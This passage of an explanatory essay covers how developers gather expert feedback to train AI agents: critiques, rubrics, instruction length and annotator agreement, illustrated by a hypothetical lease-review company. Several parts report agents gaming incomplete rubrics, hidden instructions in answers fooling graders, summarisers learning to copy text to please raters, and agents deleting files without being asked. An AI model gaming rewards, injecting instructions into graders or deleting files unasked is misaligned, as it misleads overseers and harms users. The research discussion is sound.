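AI judges have a similar weakness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20 to 30 per cent of correct verdicts from several leading models came with flawed critiques. In one example, a human critic rejected an answer about the French Revolution for its historical errors, while an AI judge preferred the other answer for its structure. The researchers improved their judges by rewarding them for making the same main points as human critics, as well as for reaching the correct verdict. They left minor complaints out of the comparison.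 The lease company could do that too if it asked lawyers to label each fault as minor, serious or critical.

### Explanations that miss the real reason

People can also explain a choice convincingly without giving the real reason for it. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 online annotators chose between AI answers, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen answer for the other one. Some annotators didn't notice and justified the answer they had rejected. Others reported nothing unusual but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. The annotators were not professionals and were judging unfamiliar text, so a lawyer reviewing a lease might do better.

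The risk for the lease company is that a lawyer dislikes a review's tone, then looks for a legal fault to justify the low opinion. A comparison without a critique would record only the lawyer's preference, but training on the critique would also teach the agent a false reason for it. The company can check for this by fixing the fault the lawyer named and later showing the same lawyer the revised review without comment. If the lawyer still dislikes it, the critique probably left out something important.

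### Contractors who use AI in secret

A contractor can also paste the review into a chatbot and submit its answer. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-written ones. Expert contractors have the same tools and may be under similar pressure to work quickly. If they did this, the lease company would be training its agent on a chatbot's judgement instead of that of the lawyer it paid.

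When an expert secretly uses a model, the developer can't tell whether the expert checked anything. OpenAI provided the model help its contractors used, so it knew which suggestions came from the model and what people did with them. Saunders and colleagues could report, for example, that labellers edited only 15.3 per cent of the model critiques they used.

*HelpSteer3* banned its annotators from using language models, but such bans are hard to enforce. Detection software is unreliable, and contractors can get around measures such as disabling copy and paste. Experienced readers may do better than software. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) found that such people are good at recognising AI-written text, but it tested them on articles, and a two-sentence comment on a lease offers far fewer clues.

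It may be more useful to test whether the lawyer has read the lease. When OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs, they checked that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The lease company could likewise plant faults that popular chatbots tend to miss, such as a notice period that an amendment has changed. An honest lawyer will miss some of these too, but one who misses nearly all of them isn't providing the judgement the company is paying for, even if they wrote every comment themselves.

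## Rubrics: experts write the marking scheme

With comparisons and critiques, the lease company needs a lawyer to judge each new piece of work. It could instead pay a lawyer to write one rubric per lease, and have an AI model apply it to every review the agent writes of that lease. In a study by Vidgen and colleagues, experts wrote about four criteria for each of 480 office tasks, and a model reused them to make about 125,000 judgements on the work of eight agents.

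The developer's instruction can stay short because the expert now supplies the detailed standard. The lease company might write:

"Write the review you would send this client. Then list what any good review of this lease must say, and the mistakes that would make you reject one. Word each item so that someone who hasn't read the lease could mark it true or false."

The lawyers still decide what matters, but they do so once per lease and in writing. If the agent later gives clients too much detail, the company can look up which criteria required it.

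The drawback is that one lawyer's opinion now determines thousands of scores. Suppose the lawyer for small tenants writes the rubric for one lease and the lawyer for retail chains writes the next. The agent will learn to be thorough on the first and brief on the second. The conflict won't show up in any agreement rate, because the two lawyers never marked the same work.

### From task to marking scheme

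The expert first writes a task and an ideal answer to it. Vidgen and colleagues let their experts test draft tasks on leading AI models so that the experts could make easy tasks harder. The experts also marked their ideal answers against their own rubrics, which catches any criterion that even an ideal answer would fail.

The expert writes the criteria next. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, say that each criterion should make clear what counts as a pass, need no outside reference, test a single requirement and not depend on another criterion. "Explains correctly how the tenant can leave early" is a poor criterion, because the grader would need the lease to check it. "States that the tenant must give six months' notice" is a good one. In *Rubricon* the grading model is given only the answer and one criterion, not the original task, so each criterion has to include everything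 else the model needs to grade the answer.

The expert then gives each criterion a weight. *Rubricon* uses 5 points for critical criteria, 3 for major ones and 1 for minor ones.

A second expert should check the result, preferably by doing the task. Vidgen and colleagues had 96 of their tasks, a fifth of the set, checked this way and found minor faults in the prompt, rubric or descriptive labels of 10 per cent. With so small a sample, the true share of faulty tasks could plausibly have been anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent. All the tasks had already passed several rounds of review, so reading a rubric seems to be a weaker check than attempting the work. The researchers applied the same fixes to the rest of the set.

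### Calculating the score

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a free software package for grading with rubrics, use this formula:

score = (total weight of the criteria the answer meets) / (total of the positive weights)

Penalties have negative weights, and any total below zero counts as zero. A lawyer's rubric for one lease might be:

- States that the tenant must give six months' notice: 5
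- Warns that the tenant pays for structural repairs: 3
- Suggests which terms to negotiate: 2
- Cites a clause that isn't in the lease: −4

If a review gets the notice period and the repairs right but suggests nothing to negotiate and invents a clause, it scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4. Without the invented clause, it would score 0.8.

Developers can instead award points for avoiding an error, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does. The lawyer's last criterion would become "cites only clauses that are in the lease", worth 4 points out of 14. The same review would then score 8/14, or 0.57, and a blank page would score 4/14, or 0.29, because it cites no invented clauses.

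In training, the agent attempts each task several times, and a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares the attempts with each other. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, give the usual formula:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four reviews of the lease score 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.32. Their advantages are −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. Training makes the last two reviews more probable and the first two less so. A criterion that all four reviews meet, or that all four fail, does not affect the ranking.

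Vidgen and colleagues rank agents by how often they meet every criterion. The best agent they tested did so 24.0 per cent of the time, and it met 39.5 per cent of the criteria on average. They point out that the average score can be more informative for training, because it gives credit for partial progress.

### Can a model apply the criteria?

A grading model can be very accurate when the criteria are concrete. Vidgen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with experts on 98.5 per cent of 747 verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same model to mark long answers in a college chemistry exam, and it matched the human markers on 78.0 per cent of verdicts, or 80.7 per cent when it saw five marked examples first. The two tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that many of the office tasks used by Vidgen and colleagues require a specific figure, which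 is easier to check than a student's explanation.

Rao and Callison-Burch also had two models mark AI-written research reports against criteria from experienced AI researchers. The models gave the same verdict 78.5 per cent of the time. They disagreed on 27.9 per cent of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15 per cent of those about listing items or covering a topic in depth. Automatic grading is therefore least dependable for critical analysis, which is where developers most need experts.

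Instructions hidden in an answer can also manipulate the grader. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on marking legal answers, reports that 56.9 per cent of these attacks on rubric-based graders succeeded.

### What training on rubrics has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues, at Scale AI, trained one small language model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. They compared rubrics with a simpler reward, in which an AI judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 without criteria. In relative terms, rubrics improved the results by up to 31 per cent on the medical benchmark HealthBench and 7 per cent on a set of hard science questions.

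AI models, not experts, wrote those rubrics from reference answers, which the researchers treated as a stand-in for expert supervision. They also ran a smaller experiment using HealthBench's own questions, for which physicians had written rubrics. The table shows how well the model did on 1,000 held-out questions after each kind of training.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
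| Judge's rating, no criteria | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two scores suggest that much of what the expert contributes is already in the reference answer, and that a model can turn it into criteria. The scores are too close to show that models write better rubrics than physicians.

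In the same paper, weights mattered less than coverage. A model trained on unweighted criteria scored 38.8 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent with weights and 34.9 per cent with only the essential criteria. Those rubrics were also model-written, so a lawyer's weights might be more useful. Still, a lawyer with a spare hour should probably add criteria rather than debate whether one deserves 3 points or 4.

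Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model to follow complicated instructions, using 402 prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. On 81 prompts kept out of training, the best version scored 0.795, up from 0.756. That probably overstates the gain, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version. When a different model graded fresh answers, the gain was 0.023, which is small enough to be due to chance. Style and formatting improved most, but some problems with content and facts remained.

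A developer can also use a rubric without retraining the model. In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch gave an agent a vague one-line instruction to review scientific papers, and its reviews scored 0.47. They then gave a second model the criteria the agent had failed and had it rewrite the instruction, which raised the score to 0.85. An instruction curated by experts scored 0.82. With a different grader, the experts' instruction scored higher than the rewritten one, 0.78 to 0.74.

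### What physicians write

HealthBench, from OpenAI, is the main public collection of rubrics by medical professionals. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, nearly ten for each. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that these physicians were spread across 60 countries. OpenAI built HealthBench to test models, but several groups, including Gunjal and colleagues, have since trained models on parts of it.

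*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) reproduces one physician-written rubric in full. The user is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric has nine criteria worth 75 points in total and five penalties of 10 points each. One penalty is for recommending manoeuvres to free a baby's stuck shoulders, because a woman in labour can't perform them on herself, though the same advice could be right for a midwife. A developer with no medical staff would be unlikely to think of that penalty.

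The rubric also has faults. Four criteria, worth 37 of the 75 points, are all about getting help or reaching a better-equipped hospital. One criterion gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, but a penalty deducts 10 for suggesting light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions, so an answer could easily trigger both.

Physicians' own answers score poorly on these rubrics. When Dhole and Agichtein had a small AI model grade physician-written answers to 300 HealthBench questions, the average score was 0.37. Tkachenko and colleagues also found low scores, so they did not treat physicians' answers as ideal. This may be because experts asked for criteria list everything that could be worth saying, including points they would leave out when writing to a patient. An agent trained to earn every point could write longer answers than any doctor would. To guard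 against this, the lease company can require each lawyer's own review to pass the rubric that lawyer wrote, as Vidgen and colleagues did.

### Can a model write the rubric instead?

Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, write rubrics for HealthBench questions and compared them with the physicians' rubrics. On scales from 0 to 1, the two sets scored 0.23 for shared wording and 0.52 for similarity of meaning. The model's criteria were mostly sensible but generic. For the woman in labour, they included a transfer but omitted what she and the staff could do while waiting for transport.

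Five of that rubric's ten criteria also mistakenly deducted points for good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency. If the criteria were applied literally, a perfect answer would gain 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. Errors like this probably help explain why the model's rubrics gave the physicians' answers an average score just below zero. A lawyer writing a penalty should describe the fault itself, as in "cites a clause that isn't in the lease".

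The *RubricRAG* method shows the model physician-written rubrics for 20 similar questions before it writes its own. This raised the correlation between scores based on the model's rubrics and scores based on physicians' rubrics from 0.43 to 0.55, where 1 would mean that both rank the answers in the same order. The model also repeated itself more. A company with a few dozen good rubrics from lawyers could get better draft rubrics for new leases, but it would still need someone to check them.

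Tkachenko and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.1, and a longer process. The model drafts five rubrics for a task. A grader then applies them to sample answers from a strong model and a weak one, and the software keeps the rubric that best separates the two. Further steps add missing criteria and remove misleading ones, including any that the weak model passes noticeably more often than the strong one. This last step assumes that the strong model gives better answers. If the strong model tended to give clients too much detail, a lawyer's criterion about brevity could be removed.

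Across four benchmarks, scores from *Rubricon*'s rubrics had an average correlation of 0.428 with scores from experts' rubrics, compared with 0.393 for the next best method. The two kinds of rubric still often rank answers differently. In a training experiment on HealthBench questions, a model trained with *Rubricon* scored 4.5 per cent higher than one trained with the next best method. The researchers did not train a model on the physicians' rubrics for comparison.

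They recommend that human experts always review the generated rubrics. Their employer, Handshake AI, sells expert work, so it benefits from this advice, but other evidence supports it. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which replacing model-written criteria with human ones improved AI judges' accuracy by an average of 27 per cent. In another study they cite, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6 per cent without a rubric to 42.9 per cent with simple model-written ones. For agent safety tasks, *RUBAS* (2026) found that a human-revised rubric was generally stricter than model-written ones.

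Shaik and colleagues' experts also found correct answers easier to write than criteria. The lease company could therefore have a lawyer write the ideal review and a few notes on likely mistakes, then have a model draft the criteria and pay the lawyer to correct them.

### Gaps that an agent can exploit

An incomplete rubric is more dangerous in reinforcement learning than in an exam, because the agent gets thousands of chances to find answers that score well without being good. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France whose rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

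Fu and colleagues describe a rubric that rewards the wrong thing. A user asks for an analysis of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange, and a model-written rubric gives 3 points for listing them all. The researchers got a better rubric by having the model write criteria from five points of view. It gives points for saying that the request is impractical and proposing a narrower one. The lease company could similarly ask a small business owner to add criteria to a lawyer's rubric.

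*Rubric Armor* looks for gaps in a rubric before training starts. One AI model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a judge confirms that the answer has a serious fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats. On pairs of answers where one was known to be better, the revised rubrics gave that answer the higher score 77.1 per cent of the time, up from 70.1 per cent for the originals. The revised rubrics were hardly any longer, so the improvement came from better criteria.

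The attacking model had to write out the bad answers. When it only described possible faults, accuracy reached just 71.7 per cent. AI models did all of this work, but lawyers could do it too. A second lawyer could try to write the worst review that would still get full marks, then add a criterion that would catch it.

### What the criteria leave out

A rubric contains only what the expert managed to put into words. This may partly explain why the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, by Yang and colleagues, did better with comparisons than with a rubric. Their comparisons scored 0.908 and their rubric marks 0.150, on a scale where 0 means no relationship to the intended order of quality and 1 means a perfect match.

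The gap may be smaller in ordinary work. As *SoK* points out, the researchers created the quality levels by prompting a model, so the better versions were better in every respect, which favors judging by overall impression. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics record those differences well. If one review catches the repair clause and another catches the notice period, a list of criteria may be more reliable than a lawyer's overall impression. *SoK* adds that nobody had tested the study's rubrics against graded answers.

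Adding up scores on separate criteria can still miss how a review works as a whole. A review might state every required fact in an order that leaves the client unsure whether to sign. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge all the criteria and asking for one overall rating, instead of adding up the points. This gives the judge some room to consider the whole answer, but makes it harder to see why it got its score.

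Rubrics also become less useful as the agent improves. Chen and colleagues note that rubrics separate poor answers from acceptable ones better than good answers from excellent ones. Once all the agent's reviews of a lease meet every criterion, they all score 1.0 and the agent learns nothing more from that lease, even if a lawyer would clearly prefer one of them.

The expert also can't anticipate everything an agent might do. If the agent finds that the floor plan attached to the lease shows the wrong office, it gets no credit unless the lawyer noticed the mistake too. Faults the expert didn't expect can also go unpenalized. Vidgen and colleagues used criteria that covered only what the finished work had to contain. When they searched the trajectories separately, they found that agents had deleted files without being asked in 36 of 30,720 attempts.

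The lease company could look for such gaps by occasionally showing lawyers two high-scoring reviews and asking which they would send. When a lawyer prefers the one with the lower score, the company should ask why. If the reason is something like the floor plan, the lawyer can add a criterion for it. If the lawyer can say only that one review reads better, the company can keep the choice as a comparison and train a reward model on it alongside the rubric.

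## Do longer instructions give better feedback?

The improved instruction for the lease company's lawyers is one short paragraph. The company could write a ten-page manual instead, with rules for missing schedules, unusual rent formulas and every other problem it can foresee. That might take weeks, so the company would want evidence that a manual leads to better feedback.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from medical imaging, where extra text made no measurable difference until the researchers added pictures.

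### More text, then pictures

In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 people outline surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery. Of these, 156 came from four annotation companies and 708 were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Each person saw one of three sets of slides. The minimal set had 168 words and covered only common situations. The extended set had 446 words and added counterexamples and rare cases, such as text printed over part of the image. The illustrated set had 961 words and pictures. All five workforces (the four companies and Mechanical Turk) outlined the same 234 frames four times with each set, which gave 14,040 outlined images.

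The researchers counted a severe error when someone missed an instrument entirely or outlined something that wasn't one. Moving from the minimal to the extended text made no statistically significant difference to severe errors. One workforce made 32 per cent fewer and another made 15 per cent more, but the typical workforce showed almost no change.

The illustrated slides reduced severe errors in all five workforces, by between 14 and 52 per cent compared with the extended text. With the slides, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those under the minimal text, so an image with a one-in-three chance of a severe error under the minimal text would have a chance of about 16 per cent with the slides.

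Most of the gain came on difficult images, such as badly lit ones or those where instruments crossed. Once people had found an instrument, the pictures in the instructions didn't make their outlines significantly more accurate. The pictures apparently showed people what to look for, and people who knew that could already draw the outline.

The illustrated set also had more than twice as many words as the extended one, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the pictures. But the earlier increase in text had no measurable effect, so the pictures are the more likely cause.

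Who did the annotating mattered even more than which slides they were given. Other things being equal, a professional annotator's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times a crowdworker's, and professionals did better with every set of slides.

These professionals were good at labelling images, but they weren't surgeons. A surgeon could recognise the instruments without a picture, but would still have to learn the project's own rules, such as how to outline an instrument that is half hidden behind another. Choosing "the review you would send to a client" also differs from outlining an instrument because it often has no right answer. To keep the test fair, the researchers refused to answer questions about the slides, although a developer would normally answer them.

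The lease company's nearest equivalent to the pictures would be two or three pairs of reviews, with the better review in each pair marked and the reasons written in the margin. Preparing them would take an afternoon, and on this evidence that is a better use of time than the next nine pages of the manual.

### What annotators ask for, and what checking adds

Rädsch and colleagues surveyed 298 professional annotators at five companies, who named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of trouble concentrating and poor images. Most wanted clients to put more time and resources into instructions. They expected both fuller text and pictures to improve their work, but in the experiment only the pictures did.

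The annotators may still have had good reasons to want written instructions. They also reported that unclear instructions consistently cause delay and rework. When an image is rejected, a written rule lets the annotator show that it followed the client's own instructions, even if the rule doesn't improve the average image. Expert contractors whose performance scores aren't explained have the same reason to want written instructions.

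A developer could keep the instructions short and pay someone to correct the results. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assured*, tested this on the same kind of surgical images. At each of the four companies, experienced reviewers checked every image before delivery and made corrections where they saw fit. With either of the longer sets of slides, this review left the typical accuracy of the outlines unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2 per cent at the other two. Most of the severe errors remained. Better slides without any review helped far more than review with worse slides.

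This may be because the reviewers had the same slides as the annotators. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule for half-hidden instruments can't enforce it. Similarly, a senior lawyer who checks the others' choices against "prefer the review you would send to a client" can only add another opinion about what to send. Review helped more on some difficult images, such as underexposed ones and those with crossing instruments, so a developer that can afford some checking should use it on the hard cases.

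The 2024 paper uses the same sets of slides and the same number of crowdworkers as the 2022 paper and apparently shares much of its data, so it does not independently confirm that pictures help. It also concerns reviewers inside annotation companies, and an expert the developer hires to check the work might catch more.

### Better words instead of more words

Developers can improve some instructions by changing what they ask annotators to do, even if the instructions get little longer. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) gives an example with experts. Researchers at Meta needed people to judge AI models' answers to questions about images. The vendor Surge AI recruited specialists in mathematics and in each of 30 academic subjects. Three annotators judged each answer.

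In the pilots, annotators often disagreed about whether an answer was correct. Some marked answers down over points that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, while others presumably did not. Annotators also needed to know how to judge an answer that contained no false statement but left out nearly everything, such as "a photo of a person" for a detailed picture.

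The researchers told annotators to look for major errors and major omissions, and listed the kinds they meant: misreading the image, faulty reasoning and wrong facts. The share of answers on which all three annotators agreed rose from 61 to 75 per cent. When three people answer yes or no and don't all agree, only one of the three pairs matches, so the agreement rate between two annotators rose from about 74 to 83 per cent. When annotators judged which answer was better, the share of cases without disagreement rose from 63 to 75 per cent.

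The final instruction still fits on about a page. The published version mistakenly describes a reasoning error as "fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning and a consistent final answer". If the annotators saw that wording, they evidently worked out what the researchers meant.

These figures compare pilots with later work, not the results of a controlled experiment, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Part of it also came from asking people to overlook small faults. That is sensible if such faults are mostly a matter of taste, but it makes the feedback less useful when the agent is already good. For example, a lawyer who reports only major errors would give no feedback on two reviews that both get the law right.

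Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, ran a more controlled test of instruction wording. They asked crowdworkers already selected for careful work to mark the words in 100 film reviews that showed whether the reviewer liked the film. Three crowdworkers marked each review under each instruction.

Four of the instructions were vague and asked people to mark words or parts of the review that "support" the reviewer's opinion or are "critical for predicting" it. Another asked people to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident about the reviewer's opinion. It was only five words longer than the most similar vague instruction, but it produced the highest agreement. People also marked fewer words, 21 per cent of each review compared with between 29 and 38 per cent under the vague instructions.

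The precise version probably worked because people could cover up a word and see whether they still felt sure. A definition that only swaps one abstract phrase for another leaves people just as free to interpret it in their own way, which may be why the one-sentence definition of hate speech in Röttger and colleagues' experiment didn't raise agreement. The lease company could replace "prefer the clearer review" with "prefer the review that would leave the client with fewer questions for you". Lawyers would still use their judgement, but they would all be judging how many questions the client would have.

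Chiang and Lee also tried adding four worked examples to a vague instruction. People who saw examples with long phrases marked more of each review than people who saw examples with single words, so the examples influenced them, but agreement did not improve. With the surgical images, by contrast, pictures were what helped. One possible explanation is that people can learn from a picture of a half-hidden instrument how to treat other half-hidden instruments, but can't learn from a marked-up film review which words matter in the next one. The margin notes on the lease company's sample reviews may therefore be more useful than the samples.

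Most of the pattern in the wording results also disappeared when Chiang and Lee repeated the exercise with common-sense questions, and people agreed fairly well whatever the instruction. These questions were shorter and less open to opinion. Precise wording may matter most when people would otherwise apply different standards, as the two property lawyers do.

### When the criteria were too simple

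Developers can also write instructions that are too short. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how this nearly spoiled a large dataset of judgements about the safety of chatbot answers. The researchers, at Peking University, worked with about 70 crowdworkers whom a data-labelling company had chosen from roughly 200 candidates. Each had matched the researchers' answers at least 90 per cent of the time on a test. They were skilled annotators, but not specialists in law or medicine.

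At first, the annotators decided in one pass whether an answer was safe, then ranked several answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. They disagreed with the researchers about what "harmless" meant, particularly when the question itself was harmful. It was unclear whether a false answer counted as harmful, and how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control. A wrong safety label made the ranking based on it worthless, so the researchers had to discard a large share of the rankings. During the first two weeks they rejected every batch, which they blamed on overly simple criteria.

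To address this, the researchers split the judgement into two stages. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse, and ranked the answers separately. The written guide gave examples for many of these categories. In one, an answer wrongly described an election in Ukraine, but the guide classed it as safe because the mistake had no bearing on safety, law or morality. The guide classed another answer as unsafe because it wrongly said that 4,000 milligrams of salt was safe to eat. Even a careful and intelligent annotator could not have worked out this distinction without help, because the researchers had invented it for their own purposes.

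Agreement in the quality checks rose by about 15 per cent after the change. Over two months it climbed from 60–70 per cent to around 90. Ji and colleagues credit much of the rise to the series of yes-or-no questions, but the annotators were also gaining experience and asking the researchers questions almost daily, so the longer guide can't explain all of it.

The guide also helped much less with the rankings than with the labels. In the full dataset, annotators gave the same safe-or-unsafe label 82 per cent of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 51 per cent. They agreed on which answer was more helpful only 62 per cent of the time, and on which was more harmless 61 per cent, although the guide included tie-breaking rules for both. All the answers to a question came from one model, so many pairs were probably closely matched. Rules for what an answer must not contain are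 also easier to write than rules for choosing the better of two acceptable answers.

This is another reason for the lease company to use its few sentences to define its own terms. If it wants the lawyers to count a merely incomplete review as safe to send, it has to tell them so. A page of rules for choosing between two good reviews would help it less.

### Agreement in four language-model projects

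Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published agreement rates from four projects that trained language models on the choices of contractors and crowdworkers. The companies didn't select these workers for professional knowledge. The projects gave them very different amounts of guidance, but comparing the agreement rates may not show which approach worked best.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked workers at Scale AI to choose the best of four pieces of text, either summaries of online posts or story passages with a positive tone. The workers had written instructions and about 100 examples of the researchers' own choices. OpenAI's next project of this kind, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reported much higher agreement. InstructGPT (2022) used the screened contractors and detailed instructions described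 earlier. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant.

| Project | Choice | Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive tone | Best of four | Workers and researchers | 38% | 25% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Best of four | Workers and researchers | 46% | 25% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Better of two | Workers and researchers | 77% | 50% |
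| InstructGPT | Ranking several outputs | Workers and other workers | About 73% | About 50% |
| Bai and colleagues | Better of two | Workers and researchers | About 63% | 50% |

The table can't show which instructions were best. People choosing from four options match by luck half as often as people choosing from two. After correcting for chance, the 46 per cent for summaries in 2019 and Anthropic's 63 per cent are nearly the same, at 0.28 and 0.26.

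The rates also measure different things, so they can't be compared. The summarisation project's 77 per cent is agreement with the researchers, which shows whether workers understood what the researchers wanted. InstructGPT's 73 per cent is agreement among the workers themselves, who could have shared a standard that the researchers would have rejected.

Some of the choices were also harder. Ziegler and colleagues often showed workers four similar texts from the same model, and the researchers agreed with each other only about 60 per cent of the time. Compared with that, 46 per cent is much weaker evidence of a failure to follow instructions. Anthropic's interface let people record the strength of their preferences, and its researchers left out comparisons with the weakest ones. This would have removed many close calls and probably raised the agreement rate.

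The projects also differed in screening, subject matter and contact with the researchers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. The 2019 workers produced the lowest rates in the table despite having 100 examples to study, but this doesn't show that examples make people worse.

### A useful model from inconsistent feedback

Anthropic's researchers called their 63 per cent agreement with crowdworkers "poor", but the crowdworkers' data still trained a useful assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's answers to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time. That comparison somewhat favours the model, because crowdworkers with similar tastes had trained it.

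A better check uses test questions that the researchers had written earlier, each with a better and a worse answer. Anthropic's reward model picked the better answer 86 per cent of the time, while people in another company's study averaged 75 per cent. On a sample of about 320 ordinary comparisons, the largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned only from crowdworkers. It had apparently learned what the crowdworkers' judgments had in common without learning some of their individual quirks.

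This is encouraging for brief instructions, but the averaging took a lot of data. Anthropic collected roughly 160,000 comparisons, which would take the lease company's lawyers 40,000 hours at 15 minutes a pair. With a few hundred comparisons from a handful of lawyers, one person's quirks can easily end up in the reward model.

More data also can't remove a preference that nearly everyone shares. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only honest answers, but they still often preferred answers with broken web links. The researchers hadn't expected them to check facts, and the instruction gave them no reason to open the links. A longer explanation of honesty would probably have changed little. Telling them to open every link before choosing might have worked, if Anthropic had also paid for the time.

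The 2019 summaries had a similar problem. Ziegler and colleagues told workers to penalise inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying. After 60,000 human judgements, their models had learned to copy whole sentences from the original text, which is an easy way to be accurate. Some workers may also have looked for copied sentences to check accuracy quickly. Workers preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people, but not to a simple baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text.

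An agreement rate would not have revealed this, because the workers agreed on a shortcut. The same thing might happen at the lease company if its lawyers rewarded reviews that quote the lease at length, since quotations are quick to verify. The agent would then paste in clauses without explaining them. The company could prevent this by adding one sentence to the instruction, but it would have to look at the agent's work to find out which sentence to add.

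Anthropic's safety data had a flaw in the question crowdworkers were asked. When they tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour, the researchers asked them to choose the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from there. This explored bad behaviour thoroughly, but the researchers came to believe that it made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to ask for the better answer instead, which doesn't make the instruction any longer.

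### Measuring the trained agent

Developers care about how well an agent works after training, and agreement and accuracy are only proxies for that. Zeng and colleagues measured the agents' performance directly in their tests of training on critiques. They changed the AI expert's instructions, had it critique the same attempts again, and trained new agents on the new critiques.

The detailed instructions listed the kinds of mistake that mattered in customer service, such as changing the wrong order or skipping a required check, and told the expert to approve a step when in doubt. With the minimal version, the expert judged only whether the step mattered to the outcome and whether it was a mistake. The researchers tried each version with and without reference information, such as the correct actions and the criteria for success. The table shows the percentage of customer-service tasks that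 the trained agents completed.

| Instructions to the AI expert | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5 | 42.4 | 47.8 |
| Minimal, no reference information | 32.9 | 43.3 | 57.2 |
| Detailed, no reference information | 34.2 | 44.7 | 57.7 |
| Minimal, with reference information | 40.1 | 50.0 | 60.7 |
| Detailed, with reference information | 46.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 |

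With reference information, the minimal instructions kept about four fifths of the average gain from training. The detailed ones added 6.5 percentage points for the weakest agent and nothing for Nemotron. Without reference information, the extra detail added about one point on average, which could easily be chance. A list of possible mistakes doesn't much help an expert that doesn't know what the user really wants.

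The name "minimal" is slightly misleading, because the expert still received the airline's or shop's full rules and a description of every tool the agent could use, and still had to write its critiques in a set format. The comparison shows that a developer can skip explaining what counts as a mistake if it supplies the rules and the answers, but not that two questions are enough on their own. For the lease company, the equivalent would be a short instruction, the verified list of lease terms and a page on what the product is for.

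Detailed instructions might help a human expert less than they helped the model, because an AI model reads every line each time, while a lawyer may skim a manual once and work from memory. But detail could also help a lawyer more. The model had already been trained on a lot of text about customer service and judging AI agents. A lawyer who has never reviewed an agent's work may need to be told that harmless detours don't count as mistakes.

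None of these studies varied the length of the instructions given to human experts and then measured the agents trained on their feedback. Rädsch and colleagues varied the length but trained no models, Yasunaga and colleagues used real experts but compared pilots, and Zeng and colleagues trained agents but used an AI expert. Outsiders can't easily answer the question from existing data, because they often don't know what instructions the annotators read. Even in medical imaging, where a professional society asks competition organisers to publish their labelling instructions, Rädsch and colleagues found that 76 per cent of recent competitions had not done so.

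A developer could run its own small version of the experiment. The lease company could divide its lawyers at random into two groups, give one the paragraph and the other the manual, and have both judge the same pairs of reviews. It could then train one agent on each group's choices and ask other lawyers, who had seen neither document, which agent's reviews they would send.

Even the first half of this takes a fair amount of work. If each group judged 100 pairs, a rise in agreement from 61 to 75 per cent would be just large enough to distinguish from chance, and you could easily miss a smaller one. It would take less work to reuse the ten-pair screening test with the new paragraph, and add a sentence wherever the lawyers' reasons show that they misunderstood the paragraph.

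## When experts disagree

Two of the lease company's lawyers will sometimes pick different reviews of the same lease. One of them may have made a mistake, they may have read the instruction differently, or they may hold different professional views. All three look the same in the data, but each needs a different remedy.

### Mistakes, readings and judgement

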